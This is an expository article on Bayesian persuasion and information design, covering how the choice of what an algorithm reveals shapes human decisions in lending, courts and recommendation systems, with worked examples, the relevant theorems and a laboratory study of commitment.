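# Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design in AI-Assisted Decisions

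## Signals, beliefs and decisions

Information design is the branch of economic theory that studies how the choice of what to tell people affects what they do. Its best-known part, Bayesian persuasion, concerns a party who controls what someone else learns but not what that person then does. In recent years, economists and computer scientists have applied this theory to settings where an algorithm advises and a person decides, which are now common in lending, medicine, criminal justice and child protection. The *designer* chooses beforehand what the person will see, which may be a probability, a yes or a no, a coloured band, a few highlighted facts, or nothing. The *decision-maker* sees the algorithm's output and acts on it. A central question is whether the designer's choice leaves the decision-maker with a real decision or only a formal one.

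The theory rests on a few ideas about beliefs and choices, most of which predate such algorithms. One example, a bank loan, is enough to introduce them.

### A loan officer and a score

Suppose a loan officer must approve or refuse each application. Whether the applicant would repay is the *state*, the unknown fact that her decision should match. She knows from past lending that 60% of applicants repay, so her *prior*, the probability she gives repayment before she learns anything about a particular applicant, is 0.6. She approves whenever the probability of repayment is at least 0.5. Without further information, she approves everybody and is right 60% of the time.

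The 0.5 is her *action threshold*, and it comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive such a threshold for anyone who chooses between a safe action and a risky one, like a judge who can jail or release a defendant. For the bank, refusing is safe and lending is risky. Suppose refusing a good borrower costs the bank *c*₁ and making a bad loan costs it *c*₂. If the probability of repayment is *p*, lending has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*₂ and refusing has an expected cost of *p c*₁, so lending becomes the better choice once *p* reaches *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). This threshold is 0.5 if the two costs are equal and 0.8 if a bad loan costs four times as much as refusing a good borrower.

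Now the bank installs a scoring algorithm. It sorts the applicants into two equal groups and shows the officer a score of 0.9 for each applicant in one group and 0.3 for each applicant in the other. The score is the *message*, and the probability of repayment she assigns after seeing it is her *posterior*. Out of 1,000 applicants, 500 have a score of 0.9, and 450 of those would repay. The other 500 have a score of 0.3, and 150 of those would repay. She approves everyone at 0.9 and refuses everyone at 0.3, so she is right about the 450 in the first group who would repay and the 350 in the second who would default. That is 800 correct decisions in 1,000, which raises her accuracy from 60% to 80%.

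By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a state is its prior probability times the probability of the message in that state, divided by the overall probability of the message. The high score goes to 450 of the 600 applicants who would repay, a share of 0.75, and to 50 of the 400 who would not, a share of 0.125. The posterior probability of repayment after a high score is therefore (0.75 × 0.6)/(0.75 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4), which is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9.

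People easily forget the prior in this calculation. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) gives the example of a medical condition that one person in a hundred has, and a test that comes out positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. A positive result is 19 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one. But someone who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of being sick, because healthy people outnumber sick people 99 to 1.

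The officer's two posteriors average to her prior, since half of 0.9 plus half of 0.3 is 0.6. This holds for any score, because 600 of the 1,000 borrowers are good however the bank sorts them. Liang also explains this by noting that anyone who expects new information to raise her belief, on average, should have raised it already.

The converse also holds, and it matters more for what follows. For any collection of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal will produce it, provided that the signal's designer knows the state. An algorithm with imperfect knowledge has fewer options, since it can make its information less precise but not more precise. A bank with perfect foresight could design a signal that gives a loan officer a posterior of 1.0 for a fifth of applicants and 0.5 for the rest, but no signal could give an officer who understands how the messages arise a posterior of 0.9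 for all of them.

### Calibration

The officer could take a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of repayment because the score is *calibrated*, meaning that 90% of applicants with a score of 0.9 repay, and likewise at every other value. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey, explains that treating a calibrated score as the true probability does at least as well as any other way of turning scores into actions, however harmful each kind of mistake is. Only calibrated scores have this property for every possible decision. The result assumes that the person deciding has no information besides the score, but loan officers and doctors often do.

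If the software sorted applicants exactly as before but printed 0.55 instead of 0.3, its scores would no longer be calibrated. An officer who trusted them would approve both halves and fall back to 60%. Because the sorting is unchanged, an officer who kept records would eventually learn that 0.55 means 0.3 and get back to 80%. Gopalan and Hu describe a measure of miscalibration based on the gap between what a person gets by trusting the score and what she could get by reading it correctly, which is 20 percentage points here. The averaging rule would also expose the fault, because the printed values average 0.725 in a population where 60% repay.

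Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Software that printed 0.6 for every applicant would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, sums this up as "calibration is not accuracy". Calibration also doesn't determine a single correct number for an individual. The same applicant can have 0.9 under one calibrated score and 0.6 under another, because each number is an average over a different group of people. A score can also be calibrated across all applicants but badly off for a small group of them.

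### More and less informative signals

Calibration does not make one score better than another, so scores must be compared in some other way. Simeone shows that a decision-maker who cares about average results needs only the posterior that an observation leads to. Two signals can therefore be compared by the posteriors they produce and how often they produce them.

Suppose the bank adds noise. A clerk passes each applicant's band, "high" or "low", from the algorithm to the officer, but first rolls a die and swaps the label on a six. The officer knows about the die. Five-sixths of the applicants marked "high" now come from the 0.9 group and one-sixth from the 0.3 group, so a "high" applicant repays with probability 0.8. By the same arithmetic, a "low" applicant repays with probability 0.4. If the clerk swaps the label on a five as well as a six, the two posteriors move even closer together.

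| What the officer sees | Posterior after "high" | Posterior after "low" | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 80% |
| Labels swapped on a six | 0.8 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Labels swapped on a five or six | 0.7 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% |

The posteriors in each row average to 0.6, and they get closer to the prior with each step down the table. When the labels are swapped on a five or six, the message still changes the officer's belief but is no longer useful to her, because she approves at both 0.7 and 0.5. A more cautious lender with a threshold of 0.6 would still benefit from it. Since a signal's value depends on the decision, it is surprising that any general ranking of signals exists.

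The statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare signals that holds for every decision. In Blackwell's sense, a signal is *more informative* than another if adding noise to it can reproduce the other. Blackwell's theorem states that a signal is more informative exactly when it is at least as useful in every decision, for every prior and every set of costs. A rational person deciding alone therefore never does worse with a more informative signal. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved that added noise never helps. For problems with two possible states, such as repay or default, it also proved the converse, that a signal at least as useful in every decision is more informative. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that also covers signals with infinitely many possible outcomes.

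One half of the theorem can be proved with almost no mathematics. An officer with the clean score could roll a die, swap the labels, and act as she would have acted on the clerk's message. She can therefore achieve anything with the clean signal that she could with the noisy one, and she can also use the clean score as it is.

There is also a geometrical reason. At a posterior of *p*, the officer's chance of being right is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Plotted against *p*, this is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. Moving the posteriors outward while keeping their average fixed can therefore raise her average chance of being right but never lower it. Other decisions have curves of other shapes, but the curve is always convex, like the V, when the person picks the best action for herself. Statisticians call this outward movement a mean-preserving spread, and it is another form of the same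 ranking. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, notes that for signals with just two messages, the more informative signal is the one whose two posteriors enclose the other's.

For many pairs of signals, neither passes that test against the other. The officer's score produces posteriors of 0.3 and 0.9, while the earlier alternative puts a fifth of applicants at 1.0 and the rest at 0.5. Neither the interval from 0.3 to 0.9 nor the one from 0.5 to 1.0 contains the other. The officer prefers her original score because she decides correctly 80% of the time with it and 60% with the alternative. A lender that approves only at 0.95 or above prefers the alternative, which identifies 200 safe borrowers in every 1,000, because it would never lend under the original score. Which signal is better therefore depends on who uses it.

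Researchers can apply the same measure to human judgements. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compared people's estimates of the probability that a cell was a blast (an immature blood cell) before and after AI help. After correction for miscalibration, the later estimates showed very little extra spread, and far less than the AI's own output. People who worked with the original AI had taken on much of its level of certainty without getting much better at telling which cells warranted it. So people who see an informative score may not form an informative belief.

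### Advice from a designed system

Blackwell's theorem applies to a decision-maker who reads signals correctly, gets them without effort or expense, and cares only about the outcome of her own decision. Advice from a designed system can break each of these conditions. The designer may have different aims from the decision-maker, and Xu shows that such a designer can sometimes do better by withholding part of what the algorithm could reveal. The decision-maker may misread the score, and Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows that someone who overreacts to information can be worse off than with no information. She may also stop checking for herself. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters with a better AI judged job applications less accurately than recruiters with a worse one. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority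 to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show in a model why an organisation might invest less in an AI's reliability to keep its staff making an effort. Finally, she may face repercussions for disagreeing, as the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess fears when releasing a defendant whom the algorithm recommended jailing.

How much these problems matter depends on whether the designer has the algorithm reveal a score, recommend an action or decide automatically. In the loan example, replacing 0.9 and 0.3 with "approve" and "refuse" would lose nothing, since the officer can infer the number from the word. Most real scores take many values, though, and a recommendation lumps them together. Suppose the 0.9 group consists of equal numbers of applicants at 0.98 and 0.82. An officer with no knowledge of her own approves all of them, whether she sees the score or the recommendation. But suppose she discovers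 something in an interview that is ten times as likely to turn up with a defaulter as with a good borrower, whatever the score. If she had seen 0.98, she would lower her estimate of the chance of repayment to about 0.83 and still approve. If she had seen 0.82, she would lower it to about 0.31 and refuse. If she sees only "approve", she lowers it to about 0.47 and refuses all such applicants, including those at 0.98 who were still a good risk.

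The distinction between a score and a recommendation is not always clear in practice. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor may take a high risk score as an implicit recommendation to order a test.

Automating the decision removes the officer. In the basic example this does not reduce accuracy, because an algorithm that approves at 0.9 and refuses at 0.3 is right 80% of the time, the same as the officer when she follows it. She can do better only if she has information about applicants that the algorithm lacks, and uses it well.

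A designer can also mix these arrangements case by case, which is called *selective automation*. Xu describes an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm assigns risk scores to reports of child maltreatment. Reports that score above certain thresholds go to investigation automatically. For the rest, a social worker sees the score along with other information and decides. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) sets out the designer's options in a general form, applied to fact-checking. For each score the algorithm might produce, the designer chooses whether to classify the statement as true, classify it as false, or pass it to a person. A person who receives the statement may also be given the exact probability, a phrase such as "likely true", or no message.

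## What a designer can achieve by choosing what to reveal

A disclosure rule can use any set of messages and can even send them at random, so a designer has a vast number of rules to choose from. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how to find the one that serves the designer best. It also shows that the designer can often change what a rational person does, even when that person knows what the designer wants, knows how the messages are produced and never receives a false one.

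### The model

The designer and the decision-maker begin with the same prior. The designer chooses a disclosure rule, which fixes the probability of each message in each state, and the decision-maker learns which rule he chose. Chance then determines the state, and the rule generates a message. She reads it, forms her posterior by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for her. If two actions are equally good for her, then by assumption she takes the one the designer prefers.

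The designer can influence the decision-maker only by choosing the rule that determines what she learns. He cannot pay her, threaten her or change the consequences of her actions, and he cannot alter or hide a message once the rule has generated it. This last restriction is called the *commitment* assumption, and much of his power comes from it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the "state" can stand for the result of the best investigation available to the designer, so the model still applies when the designer can't discover the underlying facts exactly. For a bank's scoring software, the state would then be the score itself, and the designer would choose how precisely to reveal it.

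### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both mistakes equally, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome.

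Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits everybody, and with a perfect one she convicts the 300. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. It then points to guilt for 600 defendants, 300 of them innocent. When the judge sees this result, she puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts. The other 400 defendants are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

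| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% |

So the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. Out of 1,000 defendants, she correctly convicts 300 and correctly acquits 400, which makes her right in 70% of cases, the same as if she acquitted everyone. Nobody lies to her, she knows the investigation's error rate, and she could not do better by using its results differently, but the prosecutor gets all the benefit. She cannot be worse off than with no information, because she is free to ignore the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, those people may not be fully rational.

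No investigation could produce more than 600 convictions. The judge convicts only if at least half of the defendants with the same result are guilty, so each innocent person she convicts has to be matched by a guilty one, and only 300 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best rule therefore never lets a guilty defendant go, because he would also lose the chance to convict an innocent one, and it adds innocent defendants until the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features of this rule hold much more generally. When a decision-maker takes the action the designer likes least, she is certain that it is right, and when she is left in doubt, she is indifferent between two actions.

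The judge's freedom to acquit restrains the prosecutor. If she thought convicting an innocent person nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, her threshold would be 0.9, and he could get only 33 innocent defendants convicted along with the 300 guilty. She would then convict about a third of all defendants. But she would still gain nothing from the investigation, because he would again leave her indifferent between convicting and acquitting them.

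The same reasoning applies to an imperfect algorithm. In the earlier example, the loan officer's software gives half of the applicants a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. If a bad loan costs four units and refusing a good borrower costs one, she lends only when the probability of repayment is at least 0.8. If she sees the scores, she approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, and her mistakes cost 350 units. A vendor that earned a fee on every loan could instead show only "approve" for all 500 high scorers and a random 100 of the low scorers. Of those 600 applicants, 480 would repay, which is exactly 80%, so she would approve them all. Her mistakes would then cost 600 units, the same as if she had no software and refused everyone.

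### The value curve and its envelope

The first general method for finding the best rule starts from the fact that a rational person's posteriors average to her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property *Bayes plausible* and give a recipe for producing any such set. To find the probability of sending a message in a given state, the designer multiplies the posterior he wants the message to produce for that state by how often he wants to send the message overall, then divides by the state's prior probability. The prosecutor wants a posterior of guilt of 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The recipe therefore gives the incriminating result a probability of 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7 when the defendant is innocent and 0.5 × 0.6/0.3 = 1 when the defendant is guilty.

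The designer can therefore choose posteriors directly instead of messages. He needs the *value curve*, which gives his expected payoff at each belief the decision-maker might hold. The prosecutor's curve is a step, at 0 when the probability of guilt is below 0.5 and at 1 otherwise. With real people, a designer would have to estimate the curve from data on how they respond to scores.

Suppose a rule leads to two posteriors. If we draw a straight line between the corresponding points on the value curve, the line's height at the prior is the designer's average payoff. The highest average payoff he can achieve is therefore the height, at the prior, of the curve's *concave envelope*, the lowest curve that never falls below the value curve and never bends upwards. It is like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. For the prosecutor, the string runs straight from a height of 0 at a belief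 of 0 to a height of 1 at a belief of 0.5, and then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, which is his conviction rate. The posteriors he should aim for are 0 and 0.5, the ends of the straight stretch.

If the value curve is convex, like a bowl, every line between two of its points lies on or above it, and the longest lines are the highest. The designer should then push beliefs as far apart as he can, which means disclosing everything. If the curve is concave, like a dome, those lines lie on or below it, and he should reveal nothing. Many curves are neither, and the best rule for them often pools some states and separates others. If the designer shares the decision-maker's aims, his value curve is the same as her payoff curve, which is always convex, so he can do no better than tell her everything.

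Full disclosure can be optimal for the designer even when the designer and the decision-maker disagree. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician will choose the policy equal to *m*, her expectation of the socially best policy ω. The lobbyist would like the policy to be αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is an extreme policy that his employers favour and α measures how much they care about the facts. His payoff is minus the squared distance from that ideal. When this payoff is expanded and averaged, only the term (2α − 1)*m*² depends on the disclosure rule. This term is convex in *m* if α is above one half and concave if it is below, so the lobbyist should fund a fully revealing study in the first case and no study in the second. His choice depends on how strongly his ideal policy responds to the facts, not on how far ω\* biases it in one direction.

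Closer agreement can also reduce disclosure. If the judge convicted at 0.4 instead of 0.5, her view would be closer to the prosecutor's. His best rule would then produce posteriors of 0 and 0.4, and she would convict 75% of defendants. This rule is less informative in Blackwell's sense than the one that produces 0 and 0.5.

When a decision-maker chooses from a short list of actions, a designer can nearly always gain something. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is true if there is some finding the designer would want to share if he had it, and the decision-maker is not exactly indifferent between two actions at the start. Slightly bad news then leaves her action unchanged, so the designer can balance it against good news that changes her action. He may gain nothing when the action varies by degree. In an example from Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, a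 politician wants a bureaucrat to work harder, and the bureaucrat's effort is a concave function of his expectation about a policy. If they share a prior, no experiment helps the politician. But Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a review of the field, reports Alonso and Câmara's finding that if the two priors differ and the action depends only on the posterior mean, some experiment nearly always helps, even when the decision-maker is already mistaken in the designer's favour.

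The envelope is easy to draw for two or three states, but it can mislead when there are many. *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) describes an online platform selling a product whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The customer buys if she expects a quality of at least 0.75. The platform's best rule is to reveal only whether quality is above 0.5. Products above that line have an average quality of 0.75, so half of customers buy. If we drew the envelope of the platform's payoff against expected quality, we would predict sales to two-thirds of customers, since 0.5/0.75 is two-thirds. But that would require everyone who does not buy to face a product of quality exactly 0, and there are almost no such products.

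### Recommendations that people follow

The second method replaces beliefs with recommended actions. It depends on an argument that Kamenica and Gentzkow compare to the revelation principle, a standard result in the theory of auctions and contracts. A designer can group the messages of any disclosure rule by the action each one leads to, then replace every message in a group with a recommendation to take that action. Since the action was best for the decision-maker after each original message, it is also best when she knows only that one of them would have been sent. She therefore follows the recommendation and takes the same action in every state as before, so both parties' payoffs stay the same.

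So the designer can limit himself to one message per action, provided that each recommendation satisfies *obedience*, meaning that a person who receives it finds it best to follow it. This turns his problem into a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem for which fast standard methods exist. For the prosecutor, let *x* be the probability that he recommends convicting a guilty defendant and *z* the probability that he recommends convicting an innocent one. He maximises the conviction rate, 0.3*x* + 0.7*z*, subject to two constraints:

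- 0.3*x* ≥ 0.7*z*, so that the judge obeys "convict";
- 0.7(1 − *z*) ≥ 0.3(1 − *x*), so that she obeys "acquit".

Raising *x* increases the conviction rate and loosens both constraints, so he sets it to 1. The first constraint then allows *z* to rise to 3/7, the same answer as before.

*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) applies this method to a regulator who wants to prevent a bank run. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who leaves her money in loses 1 if the bank is insolvent and gains *y*, a number between 0 and 1, if it is solvent. Withdrawing gives her 0. Without information she withdraws, because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. She will follow the regulator's recommendations only if the probability of a run on an insolvent bank is at least 1 − *y* plus *y* times the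 probability of a run on a solvent one. If *y* is 0.9, the regulator does best by recommending withdrawal 10% of the time when the bank is insolvent and never when it is solvent. The depositor then stays in 95% of cases.

Bergemann and Morris separate two steps that the envelope combines. They first describe every outcome that some disclosure rule could produce, then ask which one a particular designer would pick. Their approach also covers several decision-makers who affect one another. A *Bayes correlated equilibrium* is a pattern of states, private information and actions in which no one expects to gain by switching to a different action, given what she knows and the action she is about to take. These equilibria are exactly the outcomes that a designer could achieve by giving people extra information.

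A designer can sometimes achieve more by sending decision-makers separate messages than by showing them all the same one. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* gives the example of an academic adviser who recommends students to two fellowship programmes. A third of the students are excellent, and each programme makes an award if the chance that a student is excellent is at least about one half. If both programmes see the same letter, the adviser can win awards for at most two-thirds of the students. If she writes to each programme separately, she can praise excellent students to both and each average student to only one, chosen at random. Half of the students praised to each programme are then excellent, so both programmes follow her advice, and every student gets at least one award.

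The argument for recommendations assumes that people always choose the best action. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) instead lets the decision-maker take any action that is nearly as good as the best one. Merging messages can then hurt the designer. In one problem with only two actions and three states, any rule that only recommends actions achieves at most half of what the best rule could.

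### When the decision-maker knows something too

The argument also assumes that the decision-maker has no information except the designer's message. The loan officer had also learned something from her interview, and a single "approve" hid a difference between scores that she needed to know about. A designer can allow for this by writing an obedience constraint for each thing she might know, but the added constraints limit his choice of what to reveal.

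Bergemann and Morris work this out for the depositor by supposing that she has her own tip about the bank and that the regulator knows what it is, perhaps because it appeared in a newspaper. With *y* still at 0.9, the regulator can limit runs on an insolvent bank to 10% if she has no tip. If her tip is right 57.5% of the time, he can get them no lower than about 19%. That minimum rises to 43% if the tip is right 70% of the time and 67% if it is right 82.5% of the time. More generally, one decision-maker is better informed than another in Blackwell's sense exactly when, in every decision problem, a designer who knows what each of them knows can bring about fewer outcomes with the first than with the second. A person's own knowledge therefore helps her decide and also protects her from manipulation.

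Often the designer does not know what the decision-maker knows, and he might consider asking her before deciding what to reveal. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) studied this for a person who chooses whether to act and has private information about her own preferences, such as how burdensome she finds acting. They proved that the designer gains nothing by asking, because anything he could achieve by tailoring disclosure to her answer, he could also achieve by showing everybody the same thing.

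An earlier version of the paper (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) explains the proof. For any fixed plan of when to act, a person's expected payoff falls linearly as her cost of acting rises. Since each person picks the best plan for her own cost, the graph of payoff against cost is the upper edge of many straight lines, so it is convex. It also lies between the graph for no information and the graph for full information. For every convex graph between those two, some public disclosure rule produces it, and in this model the graph determines the designer's payoff. The result fails if there are more than two actions, or if payoffs do not depend linearly on the state.

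In their work, the best public rule reveals the exact state below a cut-off and pools everything above it, provided that people's costs follow a bell-shaped distribution (more precisely, one with a log-concave density). The reason seems to be that the share of people who act rises slowly at first as the expected state improves, then quickly, then slowly again. On the early, convex part of this S-shaped curve, disclosure increases the average share who act, while pooling increases it on the later, concave part. A scoring system would then show exact numbers for weak cases and a single "recommended" band for strong ones. The cut-off rises, so people learn more, if the designer gives more weight to their welfare or if people become more reluctant to act.

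The best rule is different when the receiver has private information about the state itself. Guo and Shmaya return to their online platform and suppose that the customer has a hunch about the product, which is favourable with probability *s* if the product's quality is *s*. Better products therefore produce more optimistic customers. The platform does best by telling customers when quality is in a middle band, roughly 0.65 to 0.88, and everyone who learns this buys. It pools the very best products with mediocre ones, between about 0.45 and 0.65, and only customers with a favourable hunch buy from this group. Pooling loses few sales of the best products because customers seldom have an unfavourable hunch about them. About 45% of customers buy, compared with 50% if they had no hunches, and the optimistic ones now keep some of the benefit.

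Kamenica and Gentzkow's envelope still applies in principle when the decision-maker has private information, because the designer can average his payoff over everything the decision-maker might know. Guo and Shmaya point out that this calculation is usually very difficult. Kolotilin's *Optimal information disclosure* (2018) instead uses linear programming to find conditions under which it is best to reveal everything or nothing.

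### What commitment adds

Economists had studied strategic communication for decades before 2011, mostly in models where the sender cannot commit in advance to a rule for what to reveal. In *cheap talk*, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982, the sender learns the state and can then say anything. A prosecutor in this position would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would ignore him and convict nobody. In *verifiable disclosure*, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed in 1981, the sender can keep quiet but cannot lie. A prosecutor who always knew the truth and could prove it would prove guilt in 300 of 1,000 cases. The judge would take his silence in the other 700 as a sign of innocence and convict 30% of defendants.

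With commitment the figure is 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can give a designer more than commitment does, so their results are upper limits for designers who are less able to commit. They also show that the prosecutor doesn't need to be forced to report everything, as long as the judge sees which investigation he chose, the prosecutor learns only its result, and any claim he makes about the result is verifiable. Part of his advantage therefore comes from choosing an investigation from which he won't learn the whole truth.

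In some settings, the law or a public record provides the commitment. American prosecutors have to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers register trials before they enrol anyone. In others, the designer knows everything but follows a published rule, as a school does when it gives only coarse grades. Decision software that turns an exact score into a coloured band is most like the school. The theory applies to it if the rule is stable and users know it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people respond to a known rule as the theory predicts.

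Kamenica traces the mathematics behind Bayesian persuasion to the late 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired game theorists including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. One concern was that American negotiating tactics might reveal something about the country's arsenal to the Soviets. Aumann and Maschler modelled this as a repeated game between two opponents, only one of whom knows which game they are playing, and invented the envelope method to work out how much the informed player's moves should reveal. For decades, economists used the method mainly for repeated games. In 2007, Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo analysed a sender who decides how many pieces of evidence to generate in public. In 2010, Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal published a study of the best rule for disclosing information to a receiver who has private information about her alternatives.

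### When the best rule is hard to compute

A linear programme is easy to solve if it is small. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, examined what happens when the decision-maker has many options. Their example is a financial adviser whose client picks one of two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to be of a low, moderate or high type, with short-term returns of 0, slightly more than 1, and 2. The client cares only about these returns. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for the moderate type and 0 for the others. If the client learns everything, he picks a high-type stock whenever there is one and gets a moderate one only a third of the time. The chance is the same if he learns nothing. But the adviser can recommend the moderate stock whenever there is exactly one and otherwise recommend either stock at random. The client then gets a moderate stock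 five times out of nine. He is willing to follow the advice because the recommended stock has a slightly higher expected short-term return than the other.

The programme has a variable for every combination of state and action, and the number of states grows quickly, from nine with two stocks to about 3.5 billion with twenty. Dughmi and Xu found an efficient exact method for options that are independent and have the same probabilities in advance, as in the example. If the options are independent but have different probabilities, even computing the designer's best achievable payoff is #P-hard, so no efficient method exists unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are wrong. Choosing a few facts to highlight out of many is similarly difficult to compute.

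An approximate answer is easier to find. Dughmi and Xu's method draws a sample of possible states and solves one linear programme on it. The result comes as close as desired to the designer's best payoff, and the running time grows only moderately with the number of options and the precision required. However, obedience also becomes approximate, so the decision-maker may sometimes do slightly better by ignoring a recommendation. Dughmi and Xu proved that this is unavoidable if the designer can learn about the prior only by sampling.

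## Recommenders that serve someone else

A software vendor may earn a fee on every loan, and a drug company may sponsor a chatbot for doctors. Both advise people whose interests differ from their own. In the theory, such a designer can still persuade a rational user because he commits to a disclosure rule that she knows.

### Software as a commitment

Software can commit more easily than a human adviser. A salesman decides what to say after he meets each customer, while a program applies one rule to thousands of cases until somebody changes it. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat releasing a language model with fixed weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as this kind of commitment. They suggest that users learn the rule indirectly, by knowing which product they are using and how it has answered before.

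An auditor can also compare the rule with its results. In the earlier loan example, the vendor showed "approve" for 500 high scorers and 100 low scorers, and their 80% repayment rate was just high enough for a cautious officer to follow the advice. If the vendor raised the 100 to 200 without telling the officer, only 510 of the 700 recommended applicants would repay, or about 73%. An officer who still trusted the old rule would keep lending to applicants that anyone equally cautious would refuse if they knew the new rate.

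Her repayment records will eventually show the change. In a sample of 100 loans, chance often moves the repayment rate by four percentage points, so a fall of seven could be bad luck. In 400 loans, chance typically moves the rate by only two points, so a fall of seven is much harder to attribute to chance. An auditor who can run the software on old cases with known outcomes can find out sooner.

Such an audit covers only the version tested. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that in 2018 Amazon changed the secret algorithm that ranks its listings to also favour products that were more profitable for the company. Shoppers who had learned from experience what a high ranking meant could not tell that its meaning had changed. Free-form text is also harder to audit. An auditor can count how often "approve" is wrong, but a chatbot that words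 every answer differently has no short list of messages whose error rates can be measured.

### A laboratory test of commitment

Commitment can also be partial, for example if a vendor sometimes overrides its own rule. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested different degrees of commitment on 384 New York University undergraduates. Each played 25 rounds with changing partners. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The decision-maker earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the designer earned $2 whenever the decision-maker guessed red.

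The designer first announced a plan for how often he would send "red", "blue" or no message for each colour of ball. He then saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan. Both players knew the probability that the message would come from the original plan, which was 20%, 80% or 100%. Some designers could lie, while others could only tell the truth or send no message.

If a designer can lie, the theory predicts that persuasion fails when his original plan applies less than half of the time. He always says "red" when he revises the plan, so even if the original is completely honest, too many of the balls he calls red are blue. When the original plan applies 80% of the time, he can make up for his later lies by announcing a more honest plan. He plans to call 3/8 of blue balls red, and his revisions raise that share to one half, the same as under full commitment. If designers cannot lie, more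 commitment should reduce what people learn. A designer with little commitment ends up revealing everything, as in verifiable disclosure, whereas one with full commitment can plan to stay silent about some balls of each colour.

Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information the messages carried, using the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless to her, and 1 means they revealed the colour.

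| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Designer can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Designer cannot lie: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Designer cannot lie: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Both trends went in the predicted direction. Decision-makers also understood commitment, since they largely ignored the announced plan when it applied 20% of the time and responded strongly to it when it always applied. But many designers did not take advantage of their ability to commit. When the plan applied 80% of the time and designers were free to lie, 46% of the observed strategies were close to the prediction. In another 30%, designers reported "red" almost regardless of the ball's color, both in the plan and in the revision. Fréchette and colleagues call this *commitment blindness*. A firm that tests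 its software on thousands of customers is probably less prone to it than a student in an experiment, so the theory may describe firms better than it describes these designers.

The ban on lying more than doubled the information sent under full commitment, where it should have made no difference. In a working-paper version of the study, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) argue that this is a new reason to make misreporting harder. By the same reasoning, a regulator should ask a vendor for evidence that users can check, even if the vendor already follows a fixed rule.

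The experiment also offers evidence on whether users can protect themselves by being sceptical. Some decision-makers did not switch to red as soon as it became the better guess. A designer facing them would have earned most by sending more information than the theory recommends, with a correlation of about 0.60. In a supplement, Fréchette and colleagues describe an extra treatment in which the payoffs meant decision-makers needed a 75% chance of red before they would guess it. Designers responded with more informative plans.

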